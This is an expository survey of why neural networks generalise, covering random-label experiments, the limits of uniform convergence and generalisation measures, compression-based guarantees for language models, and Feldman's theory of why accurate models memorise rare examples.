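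- Adding more training examples increased the time needed to fit them much more for noise than for real data. This makes sense if a new real example mostly repeats patterns that the network has already found, while a new random one is simply another thing to store.
- When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. It then fell as the network fitted the noise.

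Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. A later survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), considers the evidence for this order sufficient. Arpit's team also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, could slow the memorising of noise with little loss of accuracy on real data.

This is good evidence that networks don't treat real data as a list of unrelated facts, but weaker evidence about any particular model, because a network that starts by learning patterns can still end up memorising. The contrast with random labels isn't absolute either, because networks seem to learn something about the images even when the labels are meaningless. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training first on random labels can help a network with a later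 task, though it can also hurt.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives a small example of how one training method could produce both behaviours. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average error. The model in the example multiplies each of six input features by its own weight and adds the results. It is trained on four examples, and a fifth is held out. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and shares the sixth with all the others. Both features match the correct answer, which is 1 or −1. In the "random" dataset, the sixth feature is always zero.

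All the weights start at zero. On the real dataset, every example pushes the shared weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as the others. Training stops when a private weight and the shared weight add up to 1, with the private weight at 0.2 and the shared weight at 0.8. The correct answer for the held-out example is −1, and the model returns −0.8. On the random dataset, each private weight goes to 1 and the model returns 0 for the held-out example, which gives no information about the correct answer.

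The memorising solution, with private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0, would have fitted the real dataset just as well. The model didn't reach it because the data contained a common pattern and gradient descent favours common patterns. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that this explanation can't give a dataset-independent guarantee of generalisation. Someone who knows only that the training error is zero can't tell which of the two datasets the model was trained on.

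### Can uniform convergence be saved?

After the random-label experiments, many theorists looked for guarantees that covered only the functions gradient descent tends to find. Most of these guarantees depend on norms, which measure the size of a network's weights or how far they have moved from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether such guarantees improve with more data, as real networks do.

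In one experiment, researchers trained five-layer networks on different numbers m of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset until each network correctly classified 99% of its training examples by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as m to the power −0.43, while the theoretical upper limits on that error grew at least as fast as m to the power 0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce test error to about 37% of its previous value but make the guaranteed limit at least about 4.8 times as large. The limits grew because they depend on the norms of the networks' weights, which increased with the size of the training set faster than the rest of the formula shrank.

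These networks updated their weights after every example, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the guarantees behaved better with larger batches. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such guarantees always get worse with more data. But a guarantee that does so under an ordinary choice of settings doesn't explain why networks generalise.

They then proved that in some cases no uniform convergence guarantee can work, however cleverly someone chooses the class. In their simplest case, each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the correct label, and D noise coordinates, which are random and irrelevant. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. After one pass of training on m examples, the total has two parts:

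- The signal always contributes 4 in the direction of the correct label.
- On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 in the correct direction, because the weights now include a copy of that example's own noise. On a fresh input, the noise contribution is random, with a typical size of 32√(m/D).

If there are 1,000 times as many noise coordinates as training examples, the typical size is about 1. The signal easily outweighs this, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 20,000 fresh inputs.

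Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set and leave the signals and labels alone. The signal still contributes 4 in the right direction, but the noise contributes about 32 in the wrong one, so the classifier misclassifies every example in the reversed set. Because the noise is symmetric, a random draw is just as likely to produce the reversed set as the original.

Uniform convergence therefore can't give a useful guarantee here. A guarantee that holds with 75% probability may exclude a quarter of all possible training sets, but it has to exclude the same quarter for every function. At least half of all training sets therefore remain along with their reversed versions. For almost any of these sets, the classifier trained on it has a population error near 0 but an error of 100% on the reversed set, so the margin has to be nearly 100 percentage points. This is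 true even if we restrict the class to the classifiers that training actually returns, which are all accurate and which the guarantee has to cover.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 examples to 65,000. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

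In each of the bad cases, though, the classifier does much worse on a dataset than in the population, whereas someone relying on training error worries about the opposite. Uniform convergence fails here because it limits the gap in both directions. The proof wouldn't apply to a purely one-sided guarantee, but Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided. They also say that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, and their proof doesn't show that it fails on photographs.

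*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) responds by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a predictor similar to the learned one but easier to analyse. It splits the learned predictor's generalisation gap into three parts: the difference between the two predictors' population errors, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference between their training errors. Uniform convergence is needed only for the second part.

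One example from Negrea and colleagues is linear regression with more features than data points, where the learner fits every noisy label exactly. The surrogate is the predictor the same learner would have found from noiseless labels. They prove that uniform convergence fails for the original predictor but works for the surrogate, and use this to bound the original's error. They treat a task modelled on one of Nagarajan and Kolter's similarly.

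I think this successfully defends uniform convergence as a tool for theorists, but it is little help to someone who has only a trained model and its training data. Building the surrogate in the regression example requires knowing the labels without their noise, and someone who knew those would have little need for the guarantee. Nagarajan himself moved towards measuring generalisation, and his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), introduces a way to estimate it from extra unlabelled data.

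### Do any measures track the gap?

A guarantee that is much too high could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested this for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks. Its main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three options for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate (the size of each training step). Nearly all the networks in this analysis exceeded 99% training accuracy, but their generalisation gaps varied widely.

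They scored each measure by how well its ranking of the networks matched their ranking by true gap. A score of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 means they disagree on every pair, and 0 means the match is no better than chance.

| Measure | What it is based on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | How much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 |
| VC dimension | The capacity of the architecture | −0.251 |
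| Path norm | The combined weights along all routes through the network | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | How small a change to the weights spoils the fit | 0.484 |
| True gap with a little random noise added | For comparison | 0.714 |

A score of −0.537 means the spectral bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. VC dimension also tended to order pairs wrongly, because deeper and wider networks have more capacity but usually had smaller generalisation gaps. Sharpness did best overall, ordering about 74% of pairs correctly.

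Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging generalisation measures by their average performance. They think a theory of generalisation should hold in all the cases it claims to cover, so they looked at each measure's worst case. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, such as having two layers instead of three, and checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the smaller generalisation gap. Across more than 1.6 million comparisons, they found that each measure had at least one change of setting for which it was always wrong.

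A measure could fail this strict standard and still be useful. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, and some did well in about 90% of cases on one of the two datasets. Changes in width were especially hard to test because they made so little difference. Of 4,000 such comparisons, only 328 showed a change in the gap clearly larger than random variation.

More recent work has also found problems with these measures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how the measures responded to small changes in training that hardly affected a network's accuracy. When they switched from one standard optimizer to another, the path norm of a network trained on small images of clothing fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1. They also tested a PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the trained weights with a distribution chosen before training. It was less sensitive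 to these changes, but it gave almost the same values for three datasets of very different difficulty.

A measure that Zhang and Louis recommend did track difficulty. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. That probability is high when simple functions fit the labels and very low when the labels are random, so the measure reflects how well the labels suit the network's inductive bias. It doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it is robust but can't show whether a particular training run went well. Some researchers have also obtained non-vacuous guarantees for large networks, mostly by compressing the network or adding randomness to it.

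### Judging a model from its training set alone

Many measures of generalisation have failed, and *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, without further assumptions, no right one exists. The proof covers every possible estimator, meaning any procedure that takes a training set and a learned function and returns an estimate of the function's population error. The procedure can use unlimited computation and examine the function in any way.

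Their first main result is for a class with a large VC dimension d and a training set of at most d/2 examples. No estimator can be accurate to better than about 1/8 for all learners and distributions, even if we know that some function in the class is exactly right. To see why, take d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and compare two situations:

- The correct labelling is random, and the learner happens to be one that favours exactly that labelling. It returns the correct labelling, and its population error is 0.
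- The correct labelling is random, and the learner returns a random labelling that agrees with the training set. As in the no-free-lunch proof, its population error is about 1/4 or more.

In both situations, the estimator receives a random labelling and a training set that fits it perfectly, so it cannot tell the two situations apart. The true error is 0 in one and about 1/4 in the other, so any estimate is off by about 1/8 or more in at least one of them. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit the learner, this result limits anyone trying to judge the learner's work.

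We usually know which algorithm produced the model, and this can help a great deal. If the algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, training error is a fair estimate of population error, because the function didn't depend on the sample. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns well enough on part of a rich class, no method of estimating its population error from the training sample works for every distribution, even a method that uses a complete description of the algorithm.

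The main example uses parity functions. A parity function takes a fixed subset of its input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has an error of either 0 or 50%.

Suppose the inputs have three bits, and a learner has seen that 100 gives 1 and 010 gives 0. Two parity functions fit this data. One returns the first bit, and the other returns 1 when exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. If the learner is built to favour functions that ignore the third bit, it will learn the one that returns the first bit. It is then always right if that is the true function, but wrong on the half of inputs whose third bit is 1 if the other is true. The algorithm, the training data and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the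 error rate based on them must be the same too. The best possible estimate is 25%, which is off by 25 percentage points either way.

The same preference makes the learner succeed in one case and fail without warning in the other. Gastpar and colleagues consider longer inputs and any non-random learner that has this kind of preference and is trained on at least six examples, but no more than the input has bits. They show that for every estimator, there is some parity function for which, more than 32% of the time, the estimate is off by at least 25 points. In a similar problem with 11 possible labels, errors of about 45 points occur more than 40% of the time.

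Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed ones can learn a suitable set of them, so the result applies to some networks. The first theorem covers nearly half of all combinations of learner and distribution, but almost all of those distributions have random labels. Goldblum and colleagues' compression tests showed that the labels in real datasets are far from random, so a measure could work well on every dataset people care about without contradicting the theorem. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about which published guarantees their results cover, and about whether a guarantee needs to be accurate in every case.

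They recommend that anyone who proposes a guarantee for large models should state which distributions it applies to, or which functions the algorithm can't learn. In the three-bit example, someone who knew that the third bit was irrelevant could correctly estimate the error as 0.

The theorems also don't apply to tests on held-out examples. Gastpar and colleagues regard such testing as measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. But it tells the two parity functions apart very well. A learner with the wrong one has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten of ten fresh random questions correctly.

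## Compressed models and the guarantees they support

Training accuracy and network size can't separate learning from memorising, so a useful guarantee calculated from the training sample has to take account of something else, such as the length of a description from which someone could rebuild the trained model. A model that fits random labels has to contain a lot of information, whereas a rule may take only a few lines to describe. Researchers have used this idea to get non-vacuous guarantees for language models with billions of parameters.

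### Charging for every bit

The basic result is often called the Occam bound. Its derivation starts with a single function chosen before the m training examples are drawn. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this function's training error is at least t below its true error is at most e^(−2mt²).

For a trained model, as with uniform convergence, the guarantee has to cover every function that training might have returned. Suppose we accept a total failure probability of δ, such as 5%. By the union bound, the probability that the guarantee fails for at least one function is no more than the sum of the probabilities that it fails for each. We can therefore divide δ among the functions however we like, provided we do so before seeing the data. The calculation for a class of N functions in the previous section gave each function an equal share. The Occam bound gives larger shares to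 functions with shorter descriptions, and a function with a C-bit description gets δ × 2^(−C). These shares add up to no more than δ if no description is the beginning of another, which a few extra bits can ensure.

Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ × 2^(−C) and solving for t gives the penalty:

t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's population error is at most its training error plus its own penalty. The weights 2^(−C) are a prior like Lattimore and Hutter's, except that C is the length some actual compression method achieves.

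This bound is the simplest of the PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). In the general version, training returns a probability distribution over functions, and the penalty grows with that distribution's distance from the prior. When training returns a single function, the distance is C ln 2.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model on 456,000 prompts, and the adapter, which holds all the changes to the model, takes up 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits. C ln 2 is then about 11,090, and ln(1/δ) is about 3 if δ is 5%. Dividing their sum by 912,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of 0.11, or 11 percentage points. If the model gets 70% of the training prompts right, we can be 95% confident that its population accuracy is at least 59%. A 1-megabyte adapter is 500 times larger, and its penalty is about 22 times larger, at nearly 250 points, so the bound is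 vacuous.

The formula doesn't include the original model's parameter count, because that model was fixed beforehand and only the changes need describing. It also doesn't matter how the adapter was found. If coin tosses had decided the answers to 456,000 yes/no prompts, every function would have a population accuracy of 50%. With 95% confidence, no 2-kilobyte adapter could then get more than about 61% of the training prompts right, however long someone searched. An adapter that got 95% right would have to be using a pattern that also holds for new prompts.

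### Early guarantees for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024) gave the first guarantees of this kind for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues restricted the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 so that a few kilobytes could record everything it learned. They could then guarantee that it would predict the next token wrongly at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

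The restriction made the model much worse, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. On held-out documents it scored 10.53 bits per token, where lower is better. Its guarantee was 12.12, which is useful because random guessing would get 15.62. The same network trained normally scored 4.35, but its guarantee was 70.76, far worse than random guessing.

Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues treated each token, rather than each document, as an example in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. This made m so large that much milder compression was enough. They rounded each parameter of Meta's LLaMA2 models to about 2 bits and guaranteed a next-token error of at most 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its file is longer.

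Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the proof compares each token with what would be expected given the text before it. The guarantee therefore covers only what would happen if the next token were drawn again after each passage that appears in the data.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. It proves a sharper bound whose largest term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training tokens, times ln 2, times the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, this term is 4/20 × 0.69 × 10.8, or about 1.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats per token, so the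 bound is far from vacuous.

However, this term stays at 1.5 nats as the model grows, because the description grows as fast as the data. Finzi and colleagues suspected that larger models contain less information per parameter. They estimated that the total information grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, but they had no actual code that short, so the estimate couldn't support a guarantee.

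### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) presents such a code. It describes how to repeat the training that produced a model, rather than the model's final parameters. Prequential coding, an older method, also does this, but it has to record the training data exactly, including details that no model could have predicted. Requential coding avoids most of this extra length by training a student model on text it generates itself, while a teacher model learns from real data.

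The code works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of the untrained student, the same training procedure and the same source of random numbers.
2. Both can use the student and the shared random numbers to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of text.
3. The sender uses the teacher to choose one batch from the list. The rule for choosing makes the result equivalent to a random batch written by the teacher.
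4. The sender records only the number of the chosen batch.
5. Both sides train their copy of the student on that batch, and the process starts again from step 2 with the updated student.

The recorded numbers are enough to rebuild the final student without the teacher. Each number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how much their predictions differ. If the student assigns equal probability to the letters a and b while the teacher assigns 90% to a, the number takes about 0.53 bits per letter in a large batch. If the teacher also assigns them equal probability, it takes almost no bits, because any letters the student generates will do. Prequential coding would use a full bit per letter in both cases, even though the student has nothing to learn in the second.

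In tests with 100-million-parameter models, the code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the total code length was nearly 1 bit per parameter. At exactly 1 bit per parameter, the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' bound falls from 1.5 nats to less than 0.4.

The number of bits per parameter also falls as models get larger, so the guarantee gets tighter. Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion characters of web text, with each character as a separate token. The guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 nats for a model with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 for one with 247 million, compared with about 4.6 for random guessing. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, the guarantee for the largest model was within 0.26 nats of its training loss. This gap will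 eventually vanish if the trend continues, but that extrapolates from models with at most about a billion parameters.

They also found that, among models that had reached the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. This is evidence against the idea that larger models do better simply because they have more room to store their data.

Qiu and colleagues calculated how long the code for a model would be, but didn't transmit any models. To transmit one, the sender would have to search through a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the divergence, which is impractically slow for large batches. Calculating the length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it is enough for the guarantee because the theorem requires only that a code of that length exists. A more important limitation is that the code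 describes the student and not the teacher. Someone who wants a guarantee for an existing model has to train a student to imitate it, and the guarantee then applies to the student.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous guarantees for this kind of training with billion-parameter models.

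A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same model can get the same problem right once and wrong the next time. We can account for this by imagining that all the random numbers are drawn in advance. The answer is then completely determined by the prompt, the random numbers and the model, and the usual argument applies to prompts paired with random numbers.

The adapter also had to be tiny, but training a tiny adapter directly works fairly badly. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained one of ordinary size first and used the resulting model as a teacher. They then trained a student model with a much smaller adapter to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in answers the student generated. This adapter has only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result to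 less than a kilobyte. The penalty depends only on this final adapter, so the teacher's size doesn't increase it. Without the teacher, the guarantees were 15% lower on average.

They applied this method to Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, in four domains:

| Domain | Training prompts | Size of compressed adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits |
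| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits |
| Turning questions into database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits |

The guaranteed accuracy was between 9 and 51 percentage points above the measured accuracy of the original model, and between 6 and 11 points below that of the fine-tuned student. For mathematics, the formula subtracts about 7.7 points for the length of the adapter, another 2.2 because training accuracy was measured on only 4,096 of the prompts, and about 1 for the randomness of the answers. The database adapter is slightly longer, but its length penalty is only 3.3 points because there were 2.5 million prompts.

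These guarantees are very tight, but they don't show what the adapters learned. The original model got only about 4% of the database tasks right. An answer counts only if the final query appears between particular tags, so part of the improvement could come from learning the format instead of learning to write better queries, and the guarantee would be equally valid in either case.

The theorem also assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, and the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, so the model's initial training may have included some of them. If it did, the guarantee wouldn't strictly hold. Any answers the model had memorised would raise its accuracy on those prompts without adding any bits to the adapter.

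### Whether a short description shows that a model has learned a rule

In the addition example, a compression bound easily separates the lookup table from the two rules. Just recording which 10,000 of the million pairs are in the table takes about 80,000 bits, for a penalty of about 167 points. Suppose the carrying rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the faulty rule takes 1,100, because its description must include the exception. Their penalties are about 18.7 and 19.6 points, so the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 80% for both and provides almost no reason to prefer the correct one.

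In their paper on token-level bounds, Lotfi and colleagues suggested that compressing a model should destroy memorised facts before structured patterns, because patterns have shorter descriptions than arbitrary facts. They trained GPT-2 networks on two kinds of number sequences, some generated by short arithmetic formulas and others made of numbers drawn at random from the same set. As they rounded the parameters more coarsely, the networks lost the ability to recall the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones.

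Random sequences are only a stand-in for facts about the world, but Lotfi and colleagues point to a similar 2023 result, in which smaller language models lost their recall of facts before their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. An ability that survives heavy compression is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on a long list of stored answers. But it is weak evidence about which rule the model uses, and the compressed model may not use the same rule as the original.

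A short description also means little unless the model fits its data well. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens each of text, images, random strings and trivially repetitive strings. The models trained on text had the longest descriptions, followed by those trained on images. The models trained on either kind of string had very short descriptions, in the random case because the model had learned almost nothing.

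### Compression bounds and held-out tests

The guarantees above concern average performance on the distribution that supplied the training data, or in the token-level case on passages from it. A model can meet them and still fail on every input in some rare group. Most of them apply to a compressed version of the model rather than the model people use. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nothing controls the difference between the two, so we may learn little about the original from a tight guarantee for the compressed version. This is a fair criticism, although a tester can measure the difference on fresh examples.

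Than and Phan's solution is less convincing. They divide the space of inputs into regions and add a penalty to the training error, based on how many training examples fall into each region. For a large image network with a validation error of 20%, they report a guarantee that the error is at most 30%. But their penalty depends on neither the network nor the labels, so it would also be at most 30 points for a network trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet, and its training error was about 5%. It would get a guarantee of at most 35%, but its actual error on new images was 99.9%. The theorem is supposed to cover any model fitted to the sample, so it can't be right without some further assumption.

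A held-out test avoids the problem of the stand-in and usually gives a tighter bound. The tester draws the examples after the model is fixed, so the proof only has to cover one function. δ no longer has to be divided among all the possible functions, and the term C ln 2 disappears from the formula. With 10,000 fresh prompts and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 1.2 points for a model of any size. For the 2-kilobyte adapter, about 123 fresh prompts would give the same 11-point penalty as 456,000 training prompts.

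Zhu and colleagues used this simpler formula when they tested each of their four students on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's measured accuracy. The mathematics student did best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on mathematics teaches broadly useful reasoning. That may be right, but the two domains also require answers in the same special format, which could account for some of the gain.

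Compression bounds are still useful when fresh examples are scarce, because one can train on all the data and still get a guarantee. The guarantee also covers every possible adapter at once, so it remains valid after an extensive search for the best one. Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding and needed only 4 extra bits to encode their choice.

Compression can also help explain a good test score. When a model does well on held-out examples, a short code shows that it does so with much less information than it would need to store its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its code grew. The guarantee was best after about one pass through the data and then got worse, because the model was storing more information about those particular tokens.

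## Why accurate models may have to memorise

Several theorems prove that, on some kinds of data, a learner can't come close to the best achievable accuracy unless it memorises individual examples, including useless ones. Memorised examples can also help a model get new inputs right. Yet the usual argument that a model has learned a rule treats memorising and learning as alternatives, because it takes success on new inputs as a sign that the model hasn't merely memorised. Compression bounds also make memorised examples look like pure waste, because the bounds get looser with every bit a model stores.

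### Three meanings of "memorise"

A model has memorised the label of a training example if it predicts that label only because the example was in its training set. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) scores memorisation as how often the model predicts the label when trained with the example, minus how often it does so when trained without it. Suppose a photo of a frog is mislabelled "truck". A network might always predict "truck" for that photo after training on it, but only 2% of the time otherwise, which gives a score of 0.98. For a typical frog photo with the correct label, the network might predict "frog" 95% of the time without training on it, so the score is at most 0.05.

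In expectation, the average memorisation score over all training examples equals the generalisation gap. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a gap of about 14 percentage points on real labels and 90 on random ones, so its average scores were roughly 0.14 and 0.9. So even when trained on real labels, a network that was right on 86% of new photos had memorised a fair number of its training labels.

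People who study language models often use "memorisation" to mean verbatim extraction, which is getting a model to reproduce passages of its training text. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, cite an attack whose designers estimated that at least 0.852% of the training data behind a 2023 version of ChatGPT was extractable, including personal addresses. Feldman et al. object that such measures depend on the attack used, and that small changes to the training algorithm can greatly change the result. Extraction also doesn't distinguish useful knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, from irrelevant detail.

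Memorisation can also be measured in bits. A model's excess memorisation is the number of bits it reveals about its training sample to an observer who knows the distribution perfectly but hasn't seen the sample. In the addition example, the lookup table reveals which 10,000 of the million pairs were in the sample, or about 80,000 bits. The answers in the table give no further information, because the observer already knows how to add. The carrying rule reveals nothing about the sample.

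These measures can disagree completely:

| | Label memorisation score | Can someone extract it? | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of 10,000 sums | 1 for every sum | Yes | About 80,000 |
| Poem that appears thousands of times in the training data | About 0 for each copy | Yes | Few or none |
| Mislabelled frog photo | About 1 | Perhaps not | Possibly only a few |

The poem has a low score because removing one copy makes no difference, and it adds few excess bits because anyone who knows the distribution of text already knows the poem. A claim that a model "hasn't memorised" its data therefore means little without a stated measure of memorisation.

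### Feldman's long-tail theorem

Feldman models data as a mixture of many types, which he calls subpopulations. Photos of birds, for example, include many species in many settings. A few types are common, and a long tail of rare ones makes up a large share of the data. The learner isn't given the frequency of each type, and for many types it can't reliably predict the label until it has trained on an example.

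A training set of n examples from such a distribution will contain many singletons, types that appear exactly once. Feldman proved that a learner's expected error is at least

best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, and α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that the type appears exactly once in the sample. So τ₁ is the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. If a model gets a singleton wrong, it will also be wrong on future inputs of that type, which on average make up a share τ₁ of all inputs. The full theorem adds similar penalties for types that appear two or more times.

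Feldman calculates the penalty for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting all the singletons wrong would add 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on singletons is right a tenth of the time, so guessing raises the error by about 7 points. The best achievable error is then about 15%. With two labels, guessing raises the error by about 4 points and the best achievable error is 8.5%.

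Ideally, a learner would memorise only the singletons that matter, but it can't distinguish them from the rest. In one of Feldman's examples, where each type has a yes/no label, half of all inputs come from 5,000 "atypical" types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million "outlier" types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about 1,840 atypical singletons and 5,000 outlier singletons.

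Memorising the atypical examples lowers the error by about 9 points compared with guessing, while memorising the outliers lowers it by less than a hundredth of a point, because their types will almost never come up again. The learner can't tell the two groups apart, since every singleton has appeared exactly once and its label doesn't show how common its type is. To lower the error by 9 points, it has to memorise all 6,840 singletons, about three-quarters of which are useless.

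An accurate model may also have to memorise some wrong labels. If the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label, the learner's best choice is to fit it, even though it will sometimes fit a mistake. The penalty for not fitting is smaller than it would be if labels were always right, and it shrinks as the gap in probability between the given label and the next most likely one narrows. When a mislabelled example belongs to a well-represented type, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can reduce accuracy.

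Feldman also proved that the penalty for not memorising is negligible if every type is either much more common or much rarer than 1 in n, even when the sample contains many singletons. Memorising noticeably improves accuracy only if types with a frequency of around 1 in n make up a substantial share of the data.

This creates a problem for anyone who chooses models by their guarantees. A guarantee that doesn't take account of the frequencies has to hold even if all the singletons are outliers, in which case memorising them doesn't help. Feldman shows that, in his example, a learner that used standard measures such as Rademacher complexity to choose how much to memorise would memorise no singletons. The model with the best guarantee would then be several points less accurate than the most accurate model available.

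### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether image networks behave as the theory predicts. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories), giving each network a random 70% of the training set. Each ImageNet photo was therefore included in training for about 1,400 networks and left out for about 600, so they could use the same runs to score every photo. Measuring every memorisation score directly would have taken millions of training runs, because each example needs many runs without it.

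About 32% of the ImageNet examples had scores of at least 0.3. Those with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled photos. When Feldman and Zhang removed this 32% and trained again, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it by about 2.6 points.

The difference is only 0.8 points, and the ImageNet comparison used just five training runs. It is some evidence that memorised examples are useful, especially since they include mislabelled photos whose removal should help. But it doesn't show that they provide most of the data's value. Ordinary examples seem to matter too. A random 32% of the training set contains about a third of the memorised examples. If only those mattered, and each mattered equally, removing the random set should have lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points, but it lowered it by 2.6.

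Better evidence comes from a more specific prediction, that a memorised example of a rare type should help with a few similar test images and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the handwritten digits vary much less. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image.

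In CIFAR-100, removing the training photos in these pairs (at most about 2% of the training set) lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. As the theory predicts for singletons, nearly all of this loss came from the test photos in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

Some of the effect comes from how people built the datasets. When a training photo raised accuracy on a test photo by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and in most of those cases the two were different photos of similar objects.

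These results weaken the usual argument's second step, that a system which had only memorised its data would fail on new inputs. Some correct answers on a held-out test depend on the network applying a memorised label to a similar photo. The network still needs to recognise the similarity, so it has learned something about images, but the correct answer isn't evidence that it has learned a general rule for that class.

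Feldman and Zhang also looked for where in the network memorisation happens. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised photos close to others with the same label. The layers that extract visual patterns therefore also store exceptions, so it would be difficult to split the network into a part that has learned and a part that has memorised.

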